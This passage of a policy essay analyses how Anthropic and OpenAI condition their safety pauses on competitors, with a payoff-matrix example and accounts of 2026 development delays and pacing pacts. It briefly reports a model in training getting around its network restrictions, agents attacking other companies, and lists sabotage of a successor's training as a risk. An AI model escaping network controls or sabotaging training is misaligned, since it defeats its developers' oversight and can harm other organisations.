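- **The developer didn't weaken the rules for its own benefit.** Otherwise it would be relying on a permission that it gave itself.

Many ordinary business decisions meet these conditions in a reasonably just country. A developer can usually choose its prices, its customers and the languages its model handles best without asking whether each choice does the most for the worst-off. It doesn't have to give its profits away or slow its research to protect a competitor's business. Decisions that could contribute to a catastrophe are much less likely to meet the conditions, because the harm would be irreversible and there are almost no rules on the total risk.

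Even under a complete framework, developers would have some duties beyond following the law. Suppose a regulator expects 20 releases, limits the risk of each to 0.05 percent, and enforces the limit with a standard test. One developer's model passes, but the developer learns from its own research that the real risk is closer to 5 percent. The law allows the release, but the developer should withhold the model until it has reduced the risk, because it knows the test result is wrong. It should also tell the regulator at once, since the developers of the other 19 models are relying on the same test.

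## What developers promise while the rules are incomplete

No law in force limits the combined risk from all frontier models, so for now much depends on what developers choose to hold back. The largest companies have published voluntary policies on when they will hold back, and the best-known are Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Both companies make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do.

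### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals. The promise covered training as well as release, so it worked like a self-imposed structural rule.

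Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones | Make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
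| Help expert teams make new types of these weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor | Report on the model's behaviour and how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, and publish reports that an outsider reviews | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor the company's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that it has no dangerous goals |

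Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third rows, but does not guarantee it. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. GovAI, a research organisation, points out in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined in February as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

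- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

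If instead three companies are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, neither condition holds, so Anthropic has not promised to wait. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which the public would most want somebody to slow down.

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

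Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, softens the earlier text slightly by adding that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. The addition doesn't oblige the company to pause.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests models for severe risks and decides what safeguards they need. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

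Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, which still appears to apply. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May and used it in September to classify its Astra model, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one.

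A company usually doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under that uncertainty, OpenAI keeps its safeguards, because its policy lets it relax them only after it has confirmed that a competitor released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic is free to continue, because its promise to delay applies only once it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. However, Anthropic's promise covers development, while OpenAI's clause responds to a competitor's release. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions have been met.

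### Two companies deciding whether to wait

A simple example shows why a company might make its caution conditional. Two companies each have a new model that needs more safety work, and each must decide whether to delay it or release it now. The numbers show how much each company gains.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

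If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both delayed.

Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for releasing early. Releasing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and releasing together is worth −1 instead of 1. Delaying is now better whatever the other company does, so both companies delay and get 3 each without paying any penalty, which means the rule makes both better off in this example.

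Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every early release. With a penalty of 2, it has to catch more than half of them, because at exactly half, the expected penalty is 1, so a company gains nothing by waiting. A regulator that can't observe what happens inside the companies needs much larger penalties.

The rule also has to cover both companies. If it penalises only A, B will still release. A's better choice is then to delay, which leaves it with 0 while B gets 4. American developers make this argument about Chinese competitors.

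The example assumes that the companies choose once, at the same time, and care only about their own gains. Real companies face similar choices repeatedly. If each would respond to an early release by never delaying again, a company that released early would gain 1 point now and lose 2 points in every later round. Waiting is then better if the company values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if the companies can see what the others are doing, and it fails if one thinks winning the current round would put it permanently ahead.

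Caution can also benefit a company. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. A company will delay a release even without a regulator if a good reputation is worth more than 1 point, or if the expected loss from lawsuits over an early release exceeds 1 point, but neither effect is guaranteed to be that large. The table also leaves out harm to the public, which could be far greater than anything the companies gain or lose.

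### How much companies held back in 2026

The example doesn't describe the industry exactly, because several companies delayed alone in 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

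These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they contradict the example less than they seem to. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could attack other companies, and another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws. That made continuing less attractive, so a short pause may have been in OpenAI's own interest.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no incident forced it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The National reports that Anthropic will wait longer if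 it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's other changes may cost it more in the long run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. But small-scale research and sales continue during the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches. Postponing a training run puts future income at risk but, unlike withholding a finished model, doesn't reduce income immediately.

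Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, the company can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally.

Two weeks is far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. If each generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations a year from about four to three and a half. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the wait would reduce the number of generations a year from 36 to 15. The trial could still give researchers useful practice at deciding which work counts as safety research.

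### Who can check

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing of 26 October, that it was delaying a training run by "more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed. It also objects that nobody can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Given the filing, that objection is slightly too strong. But investors mainly need to know what the delay will cost, and they can't judge whether the company used the time to make its model safer.

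The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research is exempt. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could examine unclear cases. Anthropic already works with some, according to Infocom, but it could still overrule them.

California may be unable to enforce a developer's promise to delay if that promise appears only in a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework. However, Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses such legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI also has a separate governance framework for them.

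Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments about OpenAI's safety decisions when the company restructured, and that its nonprofit parent kept control over those decisions. The group argues that the nonprofit must answer for how OpenAI handled the attack on Hugging Face. The commitments let officials question OpenAI's decisions, but they don't apply to its competitors.

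### Agreements to slow down together

Companies could also solve the problem in the example by agreeing to wait. On 4 September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying the framework would not replace government action. They proposed it because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

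Verifying that companies keep an agreement to hold back products would matter even without a penalty for breaking it. If one company can see that another has released early, it can stop waiting too, so the other's advantage doesn't last. This protects the companies better than it protects the public, since the response to one early release is a second one. Competitors that make such an agreement might also need assurance that they aren't breaking competition law.

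On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Infocom reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments. In the example, a company that broke such an agreement while the other kept it would get 4 instead of 3. Auditors could make a breach easier to notice, but that alone wouldn't remove the gain.

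On 30 November, OpenAI called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI was still asking for this in late November, which suggests that the laboratories had not yet agreed on a pace.

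### Whether a conditional promise is honest or an excuse

A conditional promise can be more honest than an unconditional one. If Anthropic expected to break its old pledge as soon as a competitor caught up, keeping it in the policy would have misled the public. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but continues partly because competitors pose similar risks, the new policy also requires it to publish that reasoning, compare its precautions with theirs, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

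But companies can also use the same promise as an excuse. If each one waits for proof that the others are careful, none has to act first, and each can truthfully blame the rest. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every competitor did, as one "that never has to be kept". The condition in Anthropic's current policy is almost as hard to meet when no company is clearly ahead, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

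The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop for several weeks without losing its position, so competition alone can't justify refusing every short delay. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a delay of a year, since the pauses don't show that a company could wait that long while its competitors continued.

A company that blames competition for its decisions also has a particular reason to honour the duty to help establish just institutions, because a law that bound its competitors would remove that pressure. Anthropic's conduct here is mixed. Amodei now asks Congress for binding limits on the pace of AI development, but the bill Anthropic circulated in October contained almost none of them.
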